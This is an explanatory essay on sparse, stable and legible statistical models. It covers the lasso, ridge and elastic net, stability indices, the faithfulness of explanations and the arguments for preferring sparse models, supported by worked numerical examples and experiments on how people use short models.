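# Sparse, Stable and Legible Explanations of Models: Why They Diverge, and When Sparseness Is Worth a Loss of Accuracy

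## What sparse, stable and legible mean

A sparse statistical or machine-learning model bases its predictions on only a few of the inputs available to it. An input is any variable the model may use, such as a gene's activity, a household's income or one pixel of an image. A dense model gives some weight, often small, to most or all of its inputs. Statisticians have long favoured sparse models, partly for accuracy and partly because a short list of inputs looks easier to understand. In the preface to *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* (2015), a textbook, Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright write that sparse models can be far "easier to estimate and interpret" than dense ones.

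The word "interpret" covers several properties in that sentence. A person may understand a model without believing it, or believe an incorrect explanation of it. A list of five inputs may be easy to read but change when an analyst refits the model on slightly different data. These properties need separate definitions because a model can have one without the others.

### Four ways to fit a linear model

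A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With $p$ inputs, its prediction for case $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij}\beta_j$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ in case $i$, $\beta_j$ is the weight on that input and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The standard way to find the weights is least squares, which minimises the total squared error over the $n$ cases in the data:

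$$E(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Least squares typically leaves every input with a non-zero weight. When there are more inputs than cases, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the data with no error at all, and these almost surely overfit, meaning that they fit the accidents of the sample along with the pattern. Three other methods guard against this by adding a penalty on large weights:

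$$\text{Ridge regression:}\quad E(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

$$\text{Lasso:}\quad E(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

$$\text{Elastic net:}\quad E(\beta) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The analyst sets the strength of the penalty with $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net all reduce to least squares. Ridge regression is the oldest, dating from a 1970 paper by Hoerl and Kennard. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) proposed the lasso, and *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) combined the ridge and lasso penalties.

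All three shrink the weights, that is, pull them towards zero. The difference between them is easiest to see when the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, because each weight then depends only on its own least-squares value. Zou and Hastie give the formulas for this case. Ridge regression divides every weight by $1+\lambda_2$. The lasso takes $\lambda_1/2$ off the size of every weight and stops at zero. The elastic net, in its basic form, does both. With $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, four made-up weights change as follows:

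| Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net (basic form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The exact zeros come from the shape of the lasso penalty. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to zero lowers the penalty by $0.1\lambda$ under the lasso but only $0.01\lambda$ under ridge regression, so ridge regression hardly ever removes an input entirely. Zou and Hastie regarded the double shrinkage in the last column as a defect and corrected it by multiplying the result by $1+\lambda_2$. In this uncorrelated case, the correction gives back the lasso weights exactly, so the elastic net has an advantage over the lasso only when inputs are correlated.

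The methods differ most when inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose the data contain the same input twice. Ridge regression gives the two copies equal weights (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*). The lasso penalty is the same however the weight is split between them, so the lasso has no unique solution and may give all the weight to one copy. The elastic net can drop inputs, but it gives identical inputs identical weights and closely correlated inputs similar ones.

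Shrinkage and sparseness are separate, although the lasso produces both. Ridge regression shrinks the weights without removing any inputs, and that can be enough to prevent overfitting. In a simulation by Hastie with 100 cases and 54 inputs, the least-squares weights were erratic. The ridge weights were much closer to the true ones and predicted better, with all 54 inputs still in the model.

### Model size and held-out accuracy

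Model size is the number of inputs with a non-zero weight. Hastie and colleagues illustrate it with crime rates in 50 American cities and five inputs. They fitted the model by least squares, then by the lasso, and then by least squares again on only the inputs that the lasso had kept:

| Input | Least squares | Lasso | Least squares, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police funding per resident | 10.98 | 8.84 | 11.29 |
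| Adults with four years of high school (%) | −6.09 | −1.41 | −4.76 |
| Ages 16–19, not in high school and not graduates (%) | 5.48 | 3.12 | 3.44 |
| Ages 18–24 in college (%) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Adults with four or more years of college (%) | 5.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Model size** | **5** | **3** | **3** |

Two inputs had almost the same least-squares weight, 5.48 and 5.50, but the lasso kept one and dropped the other. With real, correlated inputs, the lasso does not simply drop the inputs with small least-squares weights. The final column also shows that an analyst can undo the shrinkage and keep the selection.

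Analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty by held-out accuracy, which is how well the model predicts cases that were not used to fit it. Accuracy on the fitting data is no guide, because a model with enough inputs can reproduce those data perfectly. When there are too few cases to set some aside permanently, analysts use cross-validation. They divide the cases at random into, say, ten groups, fit the model on nine of them at a range of penalty strengths, and record the errors on the tenth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, then average the errors for each penalty strength.

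In the crime example, the model with the lowest average error had three inputs. Many analysts prefer a more cautious rule, which is to choose the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. With the same data and method, that rule left only one input, police funding. The sample is tiny, so the error estimates are rough, but in general a model's size depends partly on how the analyst sets the penalty.

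Sparseness is relative to the number of features available, so no particular number of features makes a model sparse. The same textbook describes a lasso model that sorts tumour samples from 349 patients into 15 classes using 254 of 4,718 genes. The model is sparse because it uses only about 5% of the genes, though few people would call 254 genes a short list. Its cross-validated error was about 10%, against 13% for a different kind of classifier that used every gene.

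Hastie and colleagues also use "sparse" in two senses. They loosely call a model sparse if few inputs "play an important role", but their strict definition requires that few weights be non-zero. A ridge model with ten large weights and 990 tiny ones is sparse only in the loose sense. The strict sense is safer because many tiny weights can together have a large effect.

The same gap separates a sparse model from a sparse explanation of a dense model. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between building a model in a form that people can read and extracting information from a model after fitting it. A list of a dense model's ten most important inputs is the second kind. In a sparse model of size ten, a list of the inputs and their weights would be the whole model. For a dense model, the list leaves predictive accuracy unchanged but may describe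 the model poorly. For example, a linear model might have 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, where ten have a weight of 0.3 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.05. The variance of its predictions is the sum of the squared weights. The top ten contribute $10 \times 0.09 = 0.9$ and the rest contribute $990 \times 0.0025 = 2.475$. Each input on the list has six times the weight of any other input, but the list accounts for only about 27% of the variance.

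### Why sparseness depends on the choice of inputs

Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from the average temperature at 100 weather stations, with a weight of 2 on the average. The model has one term when written using the average, but 100 terms, each with a weight of 0.02, when written using the individual station temperatures. Both versions make identical predictions, so the difference in size comes only from how the model is written.

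Whether a photograph is sparse also depends on how it is represented. Nearly all the pixels of a one-megapixel image have non-zero values, but engineers can rewrite the image as a sum of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns at different positions and scales. Hastie and colleagues reproduce an example in which keeping the 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients and setting the other 97.5% to zero leaves a picture that is hard to tell from the original, so the image is close to sparse when written in wavelets.

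The choice of description also affects what the lasso finds. Take a model with weights 3 and 4 on two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replace the inputs with two mixtures of them, $z_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $z_2 = 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$. The same model now has weights 5 and 0. The sum of squared weights is still 25, so the ridge regression penalty is unchanged. The sum of absolute weights falls from 7 to 5, which reduces the lasso penalty. A change of units affects both penalties, because an input that needs a smaller weight is penalised less, so analysts usually put all inputs on a common scale before fitting.

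Without limits, this freedom would make sparseness meaningless. After fitting any linear model, however dense, an analyst can define the model's weighted sum as a new input, and the model then has only one term. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, conclude that asking whether a model is sparse makes sense only for inputs chosen in advance, without reference to the outcome or the data used for fitting. Their example is a model that depends only on the first principal component, the weighted combination of inputs that varies most across the data. This model has one term when written in principal components, but as many terms as there are inputs when written in the original inputs.

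Inputs fixed in advance can still be processed or combined before they enter the model. An economist who decides beforehand to use a published price index, itself an average of many prices, may fairly count it as one input. Murdoch and colleagues describe a borderline case. To detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, researchers worked with climate scientists to design three simple features, and a model with only those three matched expert labels well. The researchers explored the images while designing the features but did not use the expert labels, so the model's small size did not result from fitting it to those labels.

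### Selection stability and prediction stability

Selection stability is the extent to which the set of chosen inputs stays the same when the data, random seed or settings change slightly. Analysts usually measure it by drawing many bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the original cases, taken with replacement and as large as the original data. They then select inputs afresh in each sample and compare the lists.

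The simplest way to compare two lists is the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debt, age, savings and rent when fitted to one sample, and income, debt, age, job tenure and card spending when fitted to another. The lists share three of seven distinct inputs, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. With more than two lists, the analyst averages the index over all pairs.

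Whether 0.43 is good depends on how many inputs there were to choose from. Two random lists of five drawn from ten candidates share 2.5 inputs on average; drawn from 100 candidates, they share 0.25. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), corrects for this. For two lists of length $k$ from $n$ candidates with $r$ inputs in common, the index is

$$\frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

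which is the overlap beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible. The lender's two lists score 0.58 if there were 100 candidates and 0.20 if there were ten.

A stability score means little unless its author names the measure, because there are many to choose from. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, counted at least 15 and found that none met all five of a set of reasonable requirements, which include a correction for chance and the ability to handle lists of different lengths. Kuncheva's index can't do the latter, which is a problem for the lasso because the number of inputs it keeps varies from sample to sample. Nogueira and colleagues propose a measure that meets all five. They also repeat a warning that, with so many measures available, researchers may end up choosing whichever one favours their method.

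The Jaccard index also ignores similarity between inputs. If the second list had contained "salary" where the first had "income", the index would have counted a complete change, although the two inputs carry almost the same information. Some measures give partial credit for such swaps. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several of them on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven inputs, and finds that their scores differ strongly from those of an unadjusted measure.

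The paper that introduced the lasso includes an example of an unstable selection. Tibshirani applied the method to prostate cancer data with eight inputs, and it kept three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. He then refitted the model on 200 bootstrap samples. The middle 90% of the coefficients for prostate weight covered a range that included zero, so in at least one sample in twenty the input had dropped out or its coefficient had changed sign.

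Prediction stability is how little the model's predictions vary under the same small changes. An analyst can measure it by refitting the model and averaging the differences between the old and new predictions on a fixed set of cases. *Stabilized Sparse Ordinal Regression for Medical Risk Stratification* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2014), which predicts suicide risk from hospital records, distinguishes it from the stability of the model itself and notes that an unstable model can still give stable outputs. In the salary example, a model that uses only salary and a model that uses only income have a Jaccard index of zero but make nearly the same predictions for everyone. The reverse can also happen, when a model uses the same five inputs at every refit but their weights, and therefore its predictions, vary widely.

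Selection stability in the plain sense is trivial for a dense model. Ridge regression keeps every input in every sample, so it gets a perfect Jaccard index without having selected anything, and Kuncheva's index is undefined. A fair comparison between a dense and a sparse model has to look at something else, such as the weights, the predictions or the top of a ranked list. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) ranks inputs by weight times standard deviation and compares the top $k$ across bootstrap samples. The mathematical proof that sparseness and stability conflict uses a different measure, the most that the error on any one prediction can change when a single case in the fitting data changes.

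### Legibility, plausibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how well a person can follow an explanation and use it to work out what the model will do. Murdoch and colleagues define a demanding form of it, simulatability, in which a person can run through the model's entire decision process in their head for any case. Their example is a seven-statement list of if-then rules, fitted to the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat will have a stroke within a year. A doctor reads down the list to the first rule that applies to the patient. The first rule gives a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and the second gives 47.8% to any remaining patient with a disorder of the brain's blood vessels.

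Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is correct. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep such criteria separate and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The top-ten list that accounted for 27% of a model's variation, for example, is partly faithful. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) surveyed more than 110 methods for explaining language-processing models and found that researchers still often overlooked faithfulness or confused it with other qualities, above all plausibility.

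An explanation can be sparse, stable or legible without being all three. In a made-up example, a bank scores loan applicants with a model that has 300 weighted inputs, and the applicant's postcode has by far the most influence. A customer asks why the bank turned them down.

- "The model refuses everyone whose surname has an even number of letters." This is legible and nothing else. A clerk could apply the rule to any applicant in seconds, but nobody would believe it and it is false.
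- "Your overall financial profile indicated a higher level of risk." This is only plausible. It sounds like a bank's reason, but the customer cannot use it to predict the next decision, and it leaves out the postcode.
- A printout of all 300 weights is only faithful. It is exactly right, but no customer could follow it. It may also look absurd, because overlapping inputs often take weights of opposite sign, and larger savings might appear to count against an applicant.

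An explanation is legible if a person can use it to forecast what the model will do, even if the forecast is wrong. The surname rule is legible because the clerk can use it to make a definite forecast, but that forecast is no better than chance. The accuracy of the forecast depends on the explanation's faithfulness.

The second answer is the dangerous one, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation could hide from users that a model relies on features such as race or gender. Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which models for predicting reoffending, college admission and credit relied on such features.

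A sparse linear model has an advantage in faithfulness because its short list of weights completely describes what it computes. Experiments are needed to determine whether people find such a list more legible or more plausible than a longer one. An explanation can also be faithful to the model without being true of the world. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, fitted to 14,199 patients, whose parts people could read one at a time. One part showed that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This described the model faithfully and was easy to follow, but the researchers found it implausible because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern arose because hospitals had treated asthma patients so aggressively that more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given those patients low priority.

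## The arguments for preferring sparse models

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers give five main reasons for preferring sparse models: people can follow them, most outcomes have few causes, no method works well on scarce data unless the true model is sparse, dense models overfit, and sparse models take few resources to use. An analyst can accept some of these reasons and reject others. For example, someone who thinks every input matters a little may still want a sparse model because it is easier to follow.

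### Fewer inputs are easier to follow

The legibility argument usually starts from the limits of human memory. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2014), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, cite the psychological finding that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. If a person has to keep a model's inputs in mind to work out what it will do, a model with fewer inputs should be easier to follow.

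Doctors use a five-input score called CHADS₂ to judge the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A 78-year-old with diabetes and a past stroke therefore scores four. A doctor can do the sum without a computer and see where each point came from. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) make the same case for larger problems in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*. They argue that when a lasso model picks a handful of factors from thousands of gene measurements, experts can compare those factors with medical knowledge, whereas a black-box model may rely on a spurious pattern that nobody notices until it causes errors.

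The memory premise is weaker than it looks, however. A person using a scorecard reads one line at a time and has to remember only the running total. Many people complete tax forms with far more than nine entries. People also group small parts into larger ones, and experts do this better than beginners. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a review of the case for simple models in science, gives the example of a computer model of human working memory with thousands of artificial neurons. The model is hard to understand neuron by neuron, but researchers can learn from it by thinking about the brain areas the neurons belong to.

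A model's form can also matter more than its size. Dubova and colleagues point out that a nonlinear formula with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, so the parameter's value is very hard to interpret. A large model in which only a few parameters are active in any given case may be easier to follow than a small one in which every parameter is active in every case.

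A defender of sparse models can reply that we should compare models of the same form. Among scorecards that add up whole-number points, one with five lines is surely no harder to use than one with fifty. Ustun and colleagues accept that sparseness is only part of what makes a model easy to understand. Their method also restricts the weights to values such as small whole numbers, and it lets the analyst fix the sign of a weight in advance so that a known danger cannot count as protective. Legibility is therefore a reason to prefer short models of a simple form, but experiments on people are needed to determine how much the shortness itself helps.

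### Most outcomes have few main causes

Another argument for sparse models is that they are more likely to be true. This argument requires both that only a few of the available inputs affect the outcome and that a method which selects a few inputs will tend to find those ones.

Hastie and colleagues present the first premise as a hope that "the world is not as complex as it might be". They hope, for example, that only some of the 30,000 or so human genes are directly involved in the development of cancer, and that a customer's ratings of 50 or 100 films are enough to show their tastes. Background knowledge about a field can give firmer grounds for assuming sparseness, or count against it. Dubova and colleagues note that if most new drugs have no effect, a model that treats a new drug as having no effect until the data show otherwise will make more reliable predictions. But they would not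 assume that aspirin has no side effects, because researchers already know that it acts on the body in several ways.

Many fields offer no theoretical reason to expect few causes. Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, wrote in a 2013 blog post that in social science "no coefficient is zero". In the comments, he gave the example of surveys that ask people how many others of various kinds they know. Older people know more older people, and women know more women. With enough data, he argued, researchers would also find that the difference between old and young varies by sex, and that the effect of distance differs between New York and Los Angeles. He added that the effects in his work vary continuously in size, rather than dividing into a few large ones and many tiny ones, a pattern that a sparse model could approximate very well.

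Biology and economics are also such fields. *Elegant Science* quotes Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, calling the preference for simple explanations "a very dangerous implement in biology". In economics, Giannone and colleagues found support for a sparse model in only one of six applications, according to their summary for VoxEU, an economics website.

A reader named Fernando objected to Gelman's post. He argued that every usable model leaves out nearly everything in the world, and that even a randomised experiment relies on exact zeros, because the random assignment must be unrelated to the participants' other characteristics. In his view, even approximate models would be useless if everything affected everything else, so the usefulness of some models shows that the world is at least partly sparse. Gelman replied that whether the world is sparse is a separate question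 from whether estimates should be, and that sparse estimates can be useful even if no true weight is zero. Fernando's argument is strong for zeros that researchers create by design, as when a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, but it gives little reason to expect zeros among inputs that an analyst collected because they might matter.

Another reader, Dean, suggested how a dense pattern could arise from sparse causes. Each person might respond to only a few things, but to different things in different situations. Suppose each of 1,000 shoppers cares about three of a product's 200 features, and the three vary from shopper to shopper. A model of one shopper needs three inputs, but a model of total sales may need nearly all 200.

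The second premise can fail even when the first is true. Ustun and colleagues note that the lasso is guaranteed to find the best sparse solution only under conditions that real data rarely meet. Murdoch and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting a selected set of inputs if small changes in the data alter it.

Leaving out an input can also change the meaning of those that remain. Dubova and colleagues describe an analysis of LEGO set prices and the minimum age printed on the box. Sets for older children appeared to cost more, less or the same depending on whether the model included details such as the number and weight of the pieces. Removing such inputs shortens the model, but a reader may then misinterpret the coefficient on age.

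Feeling that the shorter explanation must be right is weak evidence in any of these fields. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people preferred the simpler of two explanations even when that preference worked against them.

### The bet on sparsity

In 2001, the statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman argued for using a method that does well when the truth is sparse, because "no procedure does well in dense problems". Their argument, which they called the "bet on sparsity", does not require anyone to believe that the world is sparse.

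The reasoning depends on the amount of data per weight. With 100 patients and 5,000 genes, there are 0.02 patients for each weight. If all 5,000 genes matter, no method can estimate their weights accurately from so little data. If only ten matter, there are ten patients for each nonzero weight. The analyst does not know which ten matter, but researchers have shown mathematically that the lasso can still estimate the weights reasonably well. So an analyst who assumes sparseness gains a lot if the assumption is right and apparently loses nothing if it is wrong.

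*Andrew Gelman's contribution to the discussion* (2026), a comment in a statistics journal, compares this bet to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because a believer has much to gain if God exists and little to lose otherwise. Gelman objects, as he first did in the 2013 post, that the bet assumes the analyst wants to recover the true model, meaning the list of inputs that matter and their weights. In a dense world the truth is a continuous mix of effects, with no separate list to find, so he sees no reason to count failing to find one as a loss. He accepts that other fields are different. A chemist may want to know which compounds a substance contains, and a star is either in a patch of sky or not.

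If the aim is to predict, the bet has a further weakness, because shrinkage can work in a dense problem even when no single weight is known well. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, and every least-squares weight has a standard error of 0.1. The true weights are either sparse, with four at 0.5 and the other 96 at zero, or dense, with all 100 at 0.1. The squared weights sum to 1 in both cases, so the inputs can predict equally well. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated weights, summed over all inputs. This sum is also the expected squared error that estimating the weights adds to a prediction for a new case. The lasso and ridge regression each use the penalty that is best for that column.

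| Method | Sparse truth | Dense truth |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Ridge regression | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ridge regression does best in the dense case when it halves every weight. The average estimate is then 0.05 instead of 0.1, which adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the expected squared error of each weight. Halving also reduces the random error from 0.1 to 0.05, which leaves another 0.0025. The total over 100 weights is 0.5, half the error of least squares. Dropping inputs without shrinking the remaining weights would not reduce the error, because leaving out a weight of 0.1 adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$, as much as estimating it without shrinkage.

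In this example the lasso beats ridge regression by 0.33 if the truth is sparse and loses to it by 0.20 if the truth is dense. Whether to bet on sparsity therefore depends on how likely the analyst thinks each case is.

The original argument is stronger when there are far more inputs than cases. Suppose a study has 100 patients and 5,000 uncorrelated genes that all matter about equally. An analyst who knows nothing about the weights in advance cannot expect any linear method, including ridge regression, to capture more than about 2% of the predictable variation. But real inputs are usually correlated, which makes the dense problem easier. If the 5,000 genes rise and fall together in 20 groups, ridge regression needs to estimate only how each group as a whole relates to the outcome.

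Results in practice seem mixed. Brendan, a third reader of Gelman's post, had tried both penalties on several text datasets. The lasso sometimes predicted held-out cases better, but ridge was often better. This is one person's experience, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no method does well in dense problems, unless the text problems were all sparse or had plenty of data.

### Fewer inputs and overfitting

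According to the overfitting argument, a model with fewer inputs is less able to fit chance patterns in a sample, so it should predict new cases better.

This can be true even when the removed inputs matter. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, simulated data with 100 cases and one input. When the input's true weight was small enough, a model that left it out predicted better than the correct model. The standard error of the weight is about 0.1, so estimating the weight adds about $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the squared error of a prediction. If the true weight is 0.05, leaving the input out adds only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.

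But Gelman doubts this argument because ridge regression can prevent overfitting while keeping every input in the model. Dubova and colleagues distinguish between a model with few components and a model with tight constraints, which can fit only a narrow range of data. Overfitting depends on the constraints, and a strong ridge penalty tightens them without removing any components.

Sometimes a very large model predicts well without any explicit penalty for complexity. In an example that Dubova and colleagues reproduce, the data come from a cubic curve with some noise. A straight line fits them poorly and a cubic fits them well. A polynomial of degree 20 overfits badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicts well. Researchers call this double descent, because the error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. One explanation is that many polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through all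 the data points, and common fitting procedures tend to settle on a smooth one. It is still unclear how well such models do in entirely new settings.

Riha and colleagues offer an explanation of why ordinary dense models so often seem to overfit. They work with Bayesian models, in which the analyst chooses a probability distribution for the weights, called a prior, before seeing the data. A prior centred on zero acts as a penalty on large weights. Analysts commonly give each weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the model's predictions then grows with the number of inputs, even though the prior seems cautious for each weight. With $d$ uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the predictions have variance $d$ on average. If the noise also has variance 1, the inputs explain roughly $d/(d+1)$ of the variation in the outcome, which is 83% with five inputs and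 97% with 30. An analyst who adds many inputs therefore assumes, without meaning to, that the outcome is almost perfectly predictable, and the model then fits noise as if it were signal.

Their remedy is a predictively consistent prior, which keeps the expected spread of the predictions stable as the model grows. Write $\eta_d$ for the model's weighted sum of $d$ inputs, before any noise. The definition requires that the variance of $\eta_d$ under the prior stays below some fixed limit for every $d$, and that it settles down to a finite value as $d$ increases:

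$$\sup_d \operatorname{Var}(\eta_d) < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \lim_{d\to\infty} \operatorname{Var}(\eta_d) = L < \infty$$

Independent normal priors with a fixed variance fail this test because the total grows in proportion to $d$. The R2D2 prior, which Riha and colleagues use in most of their experiments, can pass it. The analyst first states a prior for $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the whole model explains. The prior then divides this among the inputs:

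$$\beta_j \sim \text{normal}(0,\ \tau^2\phi_j), \qquad \sum_j \phi_j = 1, \qquad \tau^2 = \sigma^2\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\phi_j$ is the share that goes to input $j$. If $R^2$ is 1/3 and the noise has variance 1, then $\tau^2$ is 0.5. Splitting this equally gives each weight a variance of 0.1 with five inputs and about 0.017 with 30. The prior allows for smaller effects as the number of inputs grows, without assuming that any effect is exactly zero.

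Riha and colleagues compared the two priors in simulations. In one, they used 100 cases to predict a yes-or-no outcome from up to 30 correlated inputs, all of which affected the outcome. With the R2D2 prior, adapted to yes-or-no outcomes, predictions did not get worse as they added inputs, and the models with all 30 did best. With independent priors, the larger models did worse.

A second simulation was more favourable to sparse models, because only 15 of the 50 inputs had any effect. The researchers added inputs one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved estimated accuracy. With independent priors, stopping early sometimes helped. With the R2D2 prior, using all 50 inputs did not reduce accuracy. With at least five inputs, the model with the R2D2 prior always predicted better than the one with independent priors.

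These results undermine the claim that an analyst must remove inputs to avoid overfitting. Riha and colleagues also suggest that if selecting a smaller model improves predictions, the analyst should suspect the prior. But the independent prior was a weak comparison, since analysts who choose a ridge penalty by cross-validation would normally shrink the weights more as they added inputs. All the experiments also used additive models with at least as many cases as inputs, so they did not cover the situation for which Hastie and colleagues recommend betting on sparsity.

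A dense model can also give bad answers if its prior does not suit the question. In another simulation, Riha and colleagues estimated the effect of a treatment in a randomised trial with 150 participants and 100 background inputs. A single R2D2 prior on the treatment and background inputs together shrank the estimated treatment effect far too much. When effects were weak, the model's 90% intervals contained the true effect in only 12% of runs. Giving the treatment a separate prior raised this to 90% and made the estimates as accurate as those from a model with the treatment alone. That one-input model reached 92% with no prior for the other 100 inputs, although its intervals were slightly wider.

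### Sparse models are cheaper to use

Gelman himself often uses sparse models, for what he calls "decision-analytic" reasons. He means that an analyst should weigh all the advantages and disadvantages of using a model, whatever the truth is like. He says sparse models can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable in their conclusions. His point about stability is that a larger model's conclusions can depend on the details of its penalty or prior, as they did in the simulated trial. This is different from selection stability, which is a weak point of many sparse methods.

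Sparse models can greatly reduce computing and measurement. Hastie and colleagues fitted their lasso model of 15 cancer types, which had about 70,000 possible weights, in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. Measurement is often more expensive than computing, because someone has to collect every input for every new case. Suppose a hospital assesses 10,000 patients a year with a model that needs 12 blood tests at £20 each. A model that needed only four of them would save £1.6 million a year. A short model is also easier to check for errors, and people can use it without a computer. Dubova and colleagues mention small decision trees that help doctors decide whom to treat first at the scene of an accident.

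The number of inputs is only a rough guide to cost, however. Fifty items already in a patient's record may cost nothing to use, while a single scan may cost hundreds of pounds. An analyst who wants to save money should penalise each input by its price, and the cheapest model may then have more inputs than the sparsest one. Larger models do not always need more computation either. Dubova and colleagues describe large neural networks that activate only a small part of the network for each case, so they take little computation to run. Searching for the best small model can also be slow. Ustun and colleagues penalise the number of inputs directly, unlike the lasso, and report that this takes a lot of computation but is feasible with thousands of cases and hundreds of inputs.

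An analyst who wants a small model for practical reasons can first fit the best available model with all the inputs, then look for a smaller model whose predictions are close to those of the full one. Riha and colleagues recommend this method, which is called projection predictive inference. In the simulation with 50 inputs, it produced small models that predicted very well.

Dubova and colleagues describe a similar strategy in psychology. Researchers fitted a complex machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions people made in an online experiment, then used it to improve a simpler theory of moral judgement. In both cases the dense model learns from the data, and people then use the small one.

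The objections weaken the practical argument less than they weaken the other four, because it does not depend on any claim about how many causes an outcome has. But it justifies a sparse model only if the savings are worth any accuracy lost, which varies from case to case.

### What evidence bears on each argument

Researchers can test three of the arguments on data: that outcomes have few main causes, that the bet on sparsity succeeds, and that smaller models predict better. They can estimate how many inputs matter and compare sparse models with well-shrunk dense ones on held-out cases. Testing the legibility argument requires experiments in which people try to use shorter and longer models. The practical argument concerns cost, and an analyst can assess it with a list of prices and an estimate of the accuracy lost. Proof that an outcome has hundreds of small causes would weaken the first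 three arguments, but a doctor without a computer would still have a good reason to use a score with five inputs.

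## Whether people understand and believe shorter explanations better

A short explanation might help people predict what a model will do, convince them that the model is right, or tell them why something happens. Experiments show a clear benefit only for prediction. In some tests, people found longer explanations more convincing, and a scientist can have no idea why even a very short equation holds.

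### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions.

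The researchers kept everything else the same. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and for typical apartments the two models gave identical predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The two-input model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

so it valued an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet at $878,000.

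The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, those who were given a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed best. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, which is a large effect. In a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average, the difference was about 1.0 standard deviations.

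People who saw the weights of the eight-input model were worse at guessing its predictions than any other group, including those who saw no weights. These results support the claim that short linear models are more legible, but the short model had only two inputs, and the experiments do not show how quickly the advantage fades as a model grows.

Length mattered less in experiments with if-then rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants chose a suitable item, checked a recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of the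 367 who passed the practice questions and did not pause for too long. The table gives the estimated extra time per question.

| Change to the rules | Food (seconds) | Medicine (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

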